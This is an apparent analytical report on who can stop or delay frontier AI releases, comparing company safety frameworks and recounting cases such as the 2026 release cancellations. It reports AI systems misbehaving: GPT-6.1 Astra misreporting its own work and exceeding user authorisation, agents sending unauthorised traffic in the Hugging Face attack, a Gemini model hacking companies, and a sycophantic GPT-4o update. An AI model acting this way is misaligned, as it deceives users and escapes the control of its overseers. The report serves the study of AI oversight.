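In *The Value of the Voting Right* (1994), Luigi Zingales found that voting shares on the Milan stock exchange traded at an average premium of 82% over non-voting shares. In a 1995 paper, he found a premium of about 10.5% for American companies. A small shareholder's vote is valuable only if it might decide a fight for control and the winner would gain a lot. Zingales attributed the high Italian figure to how much controlling owners there could take for themselves at other shareholders' expense, so a high premium can be a sign of abuse.

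Anthropic's shares would not allow the same calculation. Its non-voting shares generally turn into voting shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the two kinds do not trade side by side. The trust's shares carry the power to elect directors, which matters most for safety, but they give no right to profits. The market therefore puts no separate price on that power.

Bondholders sell their consent more openly. A company that wants to relax a promise in its bonds, such as a limit on further borrowing, often offers a fee to bondholders who agree. Suppose the change would make each $1,000 bond worth $20 less, and the company offers $5 per bond to everyone who votes yes, payable if a majority does. A small bondholder knows her vote will hardly affect the result, so she votes yes to get the $5. If all of them reason this way, the change passes and each loses $15 per bond after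 the fee. The $5 fee therefore understates what the right to refuse was worth.

In an extreme case in 2010, Anglo Irish Bank offered some of its bondholders new bonds worth 20 cents for each euro of the old ones. To accept, they had to vote for a change that let the bank buy out everyone else at one cent per €1,000. An English court ruled in 2012 that the majority could not lawfully use its votes in this way. Such offers do not always harm bondholders, however. Marcel Kahan and Bruce Tuckman (1993), in *Do Bondholders Lose from Junk Bond Covenant Changes?*, found that bond prices tended to rise around requests for consent. A single safety committee is in a stronger position than scattered bondholders because it knows that its answer decides the matter.

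The best-known study of the price of a political vote is Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). Temporary members of the council serve two-year terms, so Kuziemko and Werker could compare the aid each country received on and off the council, using data from 1946 to 2001. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined, and UN aid rose by 8%. The American increase was about $16 million a year for a typical developing country.

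Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the council and fell back after its term ended, which makes other causes, such as the country's growing importance in the world, less likely. The increase also depended on how much the council mattered that year, which Kuziemko and Werker judged by how often the New York Times mentioned it. In the most important years, the extra American aid came to about $45 million.

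Temporary members have no veto, and it takes seven of them to block a resolution that all five permanent members support. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each temporary member 0.19% of the power, which would hardly explain a 59% rise in aid. Perhaps the United States was also paying for a larger majority or for goodwill.

A holder can also receive easier terms instead of money. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2015) found in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* that temporary members of the UN Security Council got loans from the International Monetary Fund with about 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers. The nearest cases in AI are the terms that state attorneys general won from OpenAI over its restructuring and those that the US government won from Anthropic.

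The main problem with measuring a veto's value by its price is that a price exists only if the holder is willing to sell. A safety officer who would not sign off on a release for any sum has a veto with no market price, though it may be worth more to the public than one that is for sale. A holder who can only cause trouble may still get a high price.

### Outcomes with and without the right

The most direct measure of a veto's value is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. In the earlier bargaining example, the veto raised the safeguards from 20 to 70, so it was worth 50 points. For any real release, however, we see only one of the two outcomes.

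In theory and in the laboratory, one can compare outcomes with and without a veto. Suppose three people must divide a sum of money by majority vote. One of them, picked at random, proposes a division. If it fails, a proposer is again picked at random. As in Rubinstein's model, each round of delay reduces the money to a fraction δ of its previous value. Without a veto, each person gets a third on average.

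Now give one of them a veto. Call her expected share *V* and the share of each other member *N*, so that *V* + 2*N* = 1. When she proposes, she has to buy one other vote, which costs δ*N*. When either of the others proposes, he has to buy hers, which costs δ*V*. She proposes a third of the time, so:

*V* = (1/3)(1 − δ*N*) + (2/3)δ*V*

Combining the two equations gives *V* = (2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ). If δ is 0.9, she can expect about 73%, so the veto adds 40 percentage points to her share. If δ is 0.5, she can expect about 43%, and the veto adds only 10 points. The veto is worth four times as much when waiting reduces the payoff only slightly, because the others then have little reason to hurry and she can wait for a better offer.

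*Veto Power in Committees* (John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter, 2010) reports an experiment with paid volunteers that compared small committees in which one member had a veto with committees in which nobody did. The veto greatly strengthened its holder's position when the holder also made the proposal. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto holder. Committees with a veto also took longer to agree, which shrank the total they had to divide, and their agreements had less general support.

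These results broadly fit the theory and show that the veto hurt the group as well as helping its holder. But the experiment is better evidence about bargaining than about safety, because the volunteers were dividing an amount of money that everyone could see. A safety team is trying to prevent harm that it may not be able to see, and it usually does not make the proposal.

For the public, what matters is how many dangerous releases the holder stops and how many harmless ones. Imagine that one release in twenty is dangerous and would do $5 billion of harm, and that a refusal costs $300 million in delay but leads to a fix. A good reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones. Per release, the public gains and loses on average:

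- 0.05 × 0.8 × ($5 billion − $300 million) = $188 million from correct refusals
- 0.95 × 0.1 × $300 million = $28.5 million from mistaken ones

Her veto right is worth about $160 million per release. A poor reviewer with the same formal right, who catches 30% of the dangerous releases and wrongly stops 30% of the harmless ones, would bring the public $70.5 million in benefits and $85.5 million in losses, so the public would be better off without her veto.

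Nobody knows the true numbers for AI, least of all the chance and size of a catastrophe. If the harm were $50 billion instead of $5 billion, even the poor reviewer would be well worth having. This kind of calculation is mainly useful for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on.

Comparing companies that have a veto with companies that do not is an unreliable way to measure the veto's value, because a company that gives its safety team a veto probably cares more about safety to begin with and might have released its models carefully anyway. Comparing one company before and after it introduced a veto would be better, but its models and rivals also change in the meantime.

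### What an AI company could count

Some of this evidence would be easy for a company to collect. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge, how many were stopped, and how long the checking took. They consider the number that changed after a challenge the most informative. Many stops could mean that the veto holder is alert, or that earlier checks are so poor that bad releases keep reaching her.

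| What to count | How it can mislead | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions added to a release | Ten trivial conditions count for more than one important one | Many final safeguards, but rarely who asked for them |
| Days of delay | Engineering problems also cause delays | Some delays that companies choose to announce |
| Decisions changed after a challenge | A developer can ask for too much and then "give way" | Apparently no regular counts |
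| Overrides | A holder who expects to lose may not object | Apparently no regular counts |

Days of delay are the easiest of these measures to find. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some training, and Anthropic gave a reason for its delay and said how long it was: six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the delay. He presented it as the company's own choice, so its length does not measure what anyone's veto was worth. Measuring that would require a record of who asked for the delay and whether that person could have insisted on it.

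Conditions placed on a release are harder to interpret. OpenAI publishes a system card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. If the card lists twelve safeguards, a reader cannot tell whether the engineers had planned all twelve or the safety team had to insist on eight of them. A dated copy of the first release plan, made before any review, would show which safeguards were already planned. The copy should be made early enough to include features that a team later drops because it expects a refusal.

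Overrides receive the least publicity. OpenAI has promised to disclose any change it makes to its required safeguards in response to a competitor, but that promise does not cover cases where the chief executive disagrees with his advisers about a test result. Rosenbacke and colleagues would name the person who overrode a warning in a public summary. Only an independent supervisor would see the evidence and the names of the challengers, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

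Another proposal is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If the checking time shrinks, that could mean that reviewers have become faster, or that they have less chance to find anything. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why it also matters how long people take to understand a problem. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A veto over anything that happened in those two months would have been of little use to them.

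Any published count will influence the people it describes. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. A safety team that wants a high rate of successful challenges could likewise object only where it expects the company to agree, leaving the most contested releases unchallenged. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore recommend that the supervisor keep the raw logs and check a sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones.

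## What powers do safety bodies inside AI companies have on paper?

Most leading AI companies have written down when they would stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the features that these companies' safety frameworks share. But a condition takes effect only when someone decides that a model has met it. If the chief executive makes that decision, the safety staff can only try to persuade him, and they may have little to persuade him with if he can also change the condition.

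### OpenAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published rules of twelve companies. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on two staff reports, one on what the model can do and one on the planned safeguards. The chief executive then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it or order a different one. Everyone involved before the board's review works under the chief executive, so only the directors can overrule him.

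OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has four members. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others are Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024. Observers saw this as a step towards independence, according to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*. O'Brien also reports that all the members except Kolter sit on the board of the for-profit company. So three of the four people who might block a release also help run the business that would lose money if they did.

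A board normally chooses the members of its own committees and can replace them, so the committee's independence from Altman is only as secure as the board's.

Descriptions differ on whether the committee can stop a release or only delay it. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". O'Brien reported a year later that it can halt one. Kolter told him that the committee can "request delays" until the company meets certain conditions. An open-ended delay amounts to a stop if the company never fixes the problem, but an executive can refuse a request for a delay. In the 2024 text, the committee also holds its power "along with the full board", which leaves open whether its four members could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release. In practice, the committee can probably block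 a model for as long as it has the rest of the board's support.

The committee also needs to know when to do so. The company's leadership briefs it on safety tests, but OpenAI promised in 2024 that members would also regularly meet people from the safety and security teams, which gives them a way to hear about problems the leadership has played down. The four members have other jobs and would struggle to check a frontier model themselves. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

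### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to raise money more easily. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to accept the change, because they supervise charities there. They had no power over model releases, but they could obstruct the restructuring, and they used that power to get promises about safety.

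According to O'Brien, the agreements of October 2025 contain these main terms:

- Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.
- The new corporation remains formally under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's.
- He may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

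Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He seems right about the power to delay a release, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier. His separation from the corporation's board looks more significant, because he can hear what its directors hear without being responsible for the company's profits. As an observer, though, he has no vote there.

The promise to put safety first may help the other members too. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model can cite that promise when shareholders or colleagues complain about the cost.

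The larger change is that Bonta and Jennings, who are outside the company, can now object if the committee loses its power. Before the agreements, that power rested on an announcement by OpenAI, which OpenAI could have reversed. Reversing it now would also break the company's promise to them.

However, the attorneys general gave up most of their leverage when they accepted the restructuring. They can't refuse it again each time they dislike a release, so they would have to go to court. Bonta has shown he is willing to do that. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what Bonta called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But suing over past incidents is quite different from enforcing a committee's refusal in the week before a launch.

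Calvin told O'Brien that the promises could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be just words. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, Kolter would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the directors take the promises seriously.

### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for relevant decisions to train or deploy models. The officer also had to make sure that the policy had enough resources. Staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. The two then sent the decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release went ahead.

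If a release needed the officer's approval, the officer had something close to a sign-off right. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them. The distinction matters because Jared Kaplan, who held the post in February 2026, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist. A chief executive would find it much harder to push aside a co-founder than a hired safety manager. But a chief scientist who signs off on a model is partly checking his own work, and a co-founder has a great deal to gain from the model's success.

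Under version 2.2, Anthropic also promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, protection against retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the officer to the directors. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments don't let an employee stop a release, but they make it harder to ignore the rules in secret.

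The trust has more power over who runs Anthropic than over any single model. It generally elects a majority of the company's directors, but under version 2.2 of the policy it only received reports on releases and gave its views on policy changes. If it objected to a release, it could replace directors, but that is a drastic and probably slow way to influence a launch date.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 and dropped its best-known promise, which was not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic now promises to hold to its original commitments only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so this condition may rarely be met.

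Kaplan gave two reasons for the change. Anthropic had hoped its promise would lead to legislation or a treaty, and neither had come. He also argued that a company that stopped while others continued would lose its credibility on AI risk and its ability to study the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, one of the policy's originators, added that the old commitments had put pressure on staff to understate models' capabilities in their risk assessments.

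Karnofsky's point is a serious objection to automatic rules, because if a test result forces a company to stop, everyone who wants to continue has a reason to prefer a lower result. It is a weaker objection to giving someone a right to refuse, since that person could also refuse when the test results look too good to believe.

Kaplan's argument makes sense for each company considered alone. If a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, Anthropic's refusal protects few people. But the rival can reason the same way. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about competitors, so one careless company can lead others to lower their standards.

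Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, accepted that the reasoning made sense on its own terms but found the change unsettling. He objected to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit alone, because he thought it was able to but unwilling.

The old pledge was less absolute than its reputation suggested. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did when it delayed training its next model for at least six weeks. But the rewrite removed a rule that a safety officer could cite against a chief executive who did not want to stop.

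### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers had vaguer arrangements in the 2025 texts that Stelling and colleagues read.

Google DeepMind assigned reviews to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so an outsider could not tell who, if anyone, had the power to refuse a release.

Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. The promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it listed. If people could get the same help from another company's model, Meta did not have to stop. Meta's framework mentioned a leadership team that took part in these decisions but gave it no separate right to block them.

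Microsoft was the most explicit about responsibility. It gave authority over AI risks to specified types of senior executive, made the framework subject to its internal audit procedures and promised a review every six months. If something went wrong, it would be clear who should have prevented it, but that executive might also be responsible for the product.

xAI promised little. It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks it considers "material and unjustifiable", and Stelling and colleagues found almost no detail on how it would decide. A draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which went above the draft thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. When the final framework came out in August, the thresholds were gone.

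Some of the firmest rules came from companies further from the frontier. Naver, a South Korean internet company, left final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a governance board that included its general counsel and head of technology risk, and it promised an outside audit every year. These examples show that stronger rules are possible, but Stelling and colleagues also point out that such companies may face less pressure to act on their promises.

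### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, known for letting anyone download its models' weights, had no published framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of one, including conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the system. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

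- **L1:** The model is weaker in the area than the best model that anyone can already download. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model has passed its safety tests.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best downloadable model but not the best models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must study the risks further and add safeguards, and a new AI Technology Ethics Committee must approve the download.
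- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best models of any kind. The committee must approve, and DeepSeek must also show that the remaining risk is well below its limit and keep a written record of its reasoning.

For the upper two tiers, this is a right to sign off on the decision where a mistake is hardest to undo. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website does not count as approval to publish the model's weights. DeepSeek also turns off its online filters when it tests models meant for download, since a downloaded copy may run without them.

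The committee has at least seven members, who come from teams such as management, security, law, products and operations. It can invite outside experts when necessary. Most members work for the company, so they would be refusing their own employer if they blocked a release.

A model's tier can also change without any decision by the committee. Suppose a model reaches L2 in December because it is slightly better at cyberattacks than any downloadable model. If another company publishes a stronger one in March, the December model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it is just as good at cyberattacks as before. Publishing it would still give attackers another tool, perhaps a cheaper one, and each such release can lower the standard for the next company. DeepSeek could argue that the added danger is small because attackers would use the stronger model anyway.

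### The rules compared

The table sets out the main powers in these documents. Where a company's text names nobody, the practical answer is probably its chief executive.

| Company and date of rules | Who can stop a release | Who can override a refusal | Who can rewrite the rules | What outsiders can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with state agreements of October 2025 | Chief executive; Safety and Security Committee with the board | Chief executive, over his advisers; possibly the full board, over the committee | Leadership, subject to the board | Promises to two attorneys general; Californian fines |
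| Anthropic, May 2025, with the pause pledge cut back in February 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its power over management | Board, after consulting the trust | Californian fines |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Not named | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Californian fines |
| Meta, 2025 | A leadership team | Not named | The company | Californian fines |
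| Microsoft, 2025 | Senior executives responsible for the risk | Their superiors | The company | Californian fines, if its models are large enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | The company | Not named | The company | Californian fines |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Ethics committee, for downloads in the upper two tiers | Not named | The company | Nothing known |

### How the 2025 study scored decision-making

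Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for a subject the company did not mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first assessed the governance rules, and two others reviewed the scores. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

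Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, while Google DeepMind got 12%. Within governance, the study divided decision-making into four parts:

- *Rules for deciding whether to proceed.* This was the strongest part. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%, and only xAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored 10%.
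- *Plans for escalating an incident.* NVIDIA came first with 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the five companies that scored 10% or less.
- *Clear responsibility for each risk.* Microsoft scored 75%, but most companies scored 25% or less.
- *A management committee for risk.* G42 scored 90%. No other company scored above 25%, and the median was zero.

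A company can score well for its decision rules by describing exactly how its chief executive will decide, even if nobody can veto the decision. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot stop a release. On a separate test of whether anyone could challenge management, OpenAI's 50% was among the best scores, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

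All twelve companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's 2026 terms for Apollo Research offer somewhat more protection, because they limit what OpenAI may redact.

The study graded what companies had published, so a careful company with a short document could score below a careless one with a long one. It did not test whether the promised procedures would work. The researchers belong to SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high marks deserve some caution. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules.

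In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again ranked Anthropic first, even though the company had weakened its pause pledge. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek failed, but it was graded five months before it published its policy. The index covers much more than release decisions, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company's safety staff can block a release.

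### Whoever can amend the rule can remove the veto

The main weakness of these powers is that the people they restrain can usually change them. Anthropic's board only had to consult the trust before it could drop the pause pledge. xAI could leave the thresholds out of the final text without amending any rule in force.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. In its 2025 framework, it promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level without adequate safeguards in place. It was already rewriting that framework when it declared Astra Critical. The attack on Hugging Face gave it a good reason to do so, and it had also added protection, including monitoring that took about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Still, outsiders need a lot of trust in a company to accept that it is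 revising its strictest rule just as a model is about to trigger it.

Companies need to be able to change these rules. Nobody in April 2025 knew which dangers the models of 2026 would bring, and a rule that nobody could amend might block harmless releases for years while missing new risks. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek will review its policy at least once a year, which seems sensible for such a new field. But outsiders can't always tell a necessary revision from one that merely suits the company. Stelling and colleagues found several promises that had become weaker without a clear explanation, and they want companies to publish a record of each change and the reason for it.

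The law offers only partial protection. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made that much revenue about every eight minutes. The fine also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise about what it "may" do. If a precise rule becomes inconvenient, the company can amend it before the release.

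OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected, because the company cannot withdraw its promise to two attorneys general just by publishing a new framework. But most of the committee's members sit on the company's board, and they would still have to be willing to block a release.

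## Have safety bodies inside AI companies stopped or changed releases?

AI companies have delayed, restricted or cancelled several releases on safety grounds, most of them in 2026. No public account of these cases clearly shows a safety body refusing a release that the company's chief executive wanted. This may never have happened, or companies may announce their decisions but keep the arguments private. Journalists and former directors have described the cases from 2022 to 2024, so more is known about those.

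### The Deployment Safety Board

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, its statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. The board did not decide which models the companies could train. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

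This was a sign-off right over two companies, which is formally more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has today. Microsoft bypassed the board early on, in 2022, when it quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

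The evidence for the test is fairly strong. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, and Microsoft has admitted the main point. In 2024 Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models, then corrected itself and said that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand.

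Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting and asked about the breach. Microsoft does not appear to have faced any penalty. OpenAI relied on it for money and computing power, so it had little to threaten Microsoft with.

A year later, a dispute arose over whether GPT-4 Turbo, an updated and cheaper version of GPT-4, needed the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it did not. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this. Hagey also writes that Altman had earlier told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had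 approved only one.

These are accounts of private conversations, and it is unclear whether the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo in the end. But if Hagey is right, they show that an executive who can decide which models need approval can easily avoid a sign-off right without overruling anyone.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. This is the best-known test of the authority behind any veto at OpenAI, because the directors had full legal control of the business and could replace its chief executive. They were not, however, trying to stop a release.

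Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many also had money at stake, because his dismissal put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. The pressure from staff and Microsoft worked, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, now sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

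The directors' bargaining position had become very weak. If they had held out, they would have kept legal control of a nearly empty company, while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft with no nonprofit board above them. Someone who cared only about safety might reasonably have given way.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could hardly tell whether the processes worked. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be true, because a director who cannot rely on what she hears about safety has a reason to lose trust in the chief executive even if she has no objection to any particular product.

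The reversal doesn't mean staff would always defeat a safety committee. The directors removed a popular leader and gave employees very little explanation. A committee that held back one model and could point to bad test results would be asking much less of the staff, and many might support it.

Employees' freedom to leave can also make a company more careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose his company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often then become more interested in it. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention such practices mainly to fit in.

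### The hurried testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Its preparedness team had to test the model for catastrophic risks first, but the company's leaders made the final decision. Employees told The Washington Post that leaders had pressed the team to finish the tests in about a week to meet the launch date. They also said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

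Nobody is publicly known to have asked for a delay. The employees spoke anonymously, and their complaints do not show that longer tests would have changed the result. However, a test team that must meet someone else's deadline can't delay a launch, even if it finds that it needs more time.

Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. According to GZERO Media, the committee was originally set up to advise the board, and OpenAI did not announce until September that the committee could delay releases.

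In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a trial had liked the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision.

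The testers could raise concerns but not block the release, and their concerns proved correct. OpenAI promised that in future such concerns could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. The account is fairly convincing because it comes from OpenAI and makes the company look bad. It also shows how difficult such a decision can be, since the testers had only an impression and the measurements favored the release.

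The update fell within the Safety and Security Committee's remit. Zico Kolter, its chair, told O'Brien that the committee deals with AI's effects on people's mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But in November 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed this since.

### The delays and restrictions of 2026

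| Model | What the company did | Who could refuse under company rules | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Gave access only to selected users | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic; no objector named |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Kept the most advanced cyber functions for a few testers | Chief executive; Safety and Security Committee with the board | OpenAI; no objector named |
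| Muse, September | Delayed the launch | A leadership team | Meta; announced by Mark Zuckerberg |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancelled the planned October release | Chief executive; Safety and Security Committee with the board | OpenAI, reportedly after researchers raised concerns |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Withheld the model from the general public | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Google; no objector named |
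| New frontier Claude models, November | Paused general release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic; announced by Dario Amodei |

**Claude Mythos Preview.** Anthropic restricted this model after it had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The Decoder compares this with OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Some researchers thought that was sensible, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version nine months later. The Decoder finds the case for caution much stronger with Mythos, because what the model had done already showed the danger.

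Firstpost reported that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to delay risky deployments less than two months before it announced the restriction on Mythos. So the old commitment probably did not require the restriction, which looks like a choice by Anthropic's leaders. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of Anthropic, quotes the remark and adds that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

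OpenAI limited the release of **GPT-6 Astra** but did not stop it. After rating the model's cyber abilities as Critical, the company would have struggled to justify releasing them to everyone. There is no public sign that the Safety Advisory Group had to insist on the limits, or that Altman wanted a wider release than it advised.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** This is the strongest case for the view that safety tests now affect releases. OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report and calls such a cancellation rare. The model was better than earlier ones at completing long tasks without help. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects:

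- It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- It more often went beyond what users had authorised, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this problem.

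Jain gave the reasons publicly but may not have made the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and Reporter.gr attribute the decision to OpenAI and do not mention Kolter's committee. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says, briefly and in a list of incidents, that OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had voiced. If so, the researchers persuaded someone with the power to cancel the launch. Altman might still have cancelled the release without their objections, or the committee might have stopped it if he had not.

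OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Cancelling a release the day before its developer conference was awkward, but it probably hurt the company's business much less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. The disclosure followed an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Google may have restricted Argon because its reviewers objected, because its leaders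 feared another embarrassment, or both. Its framework doesn't name its governance bodies, and it doesn't help determine the reason.

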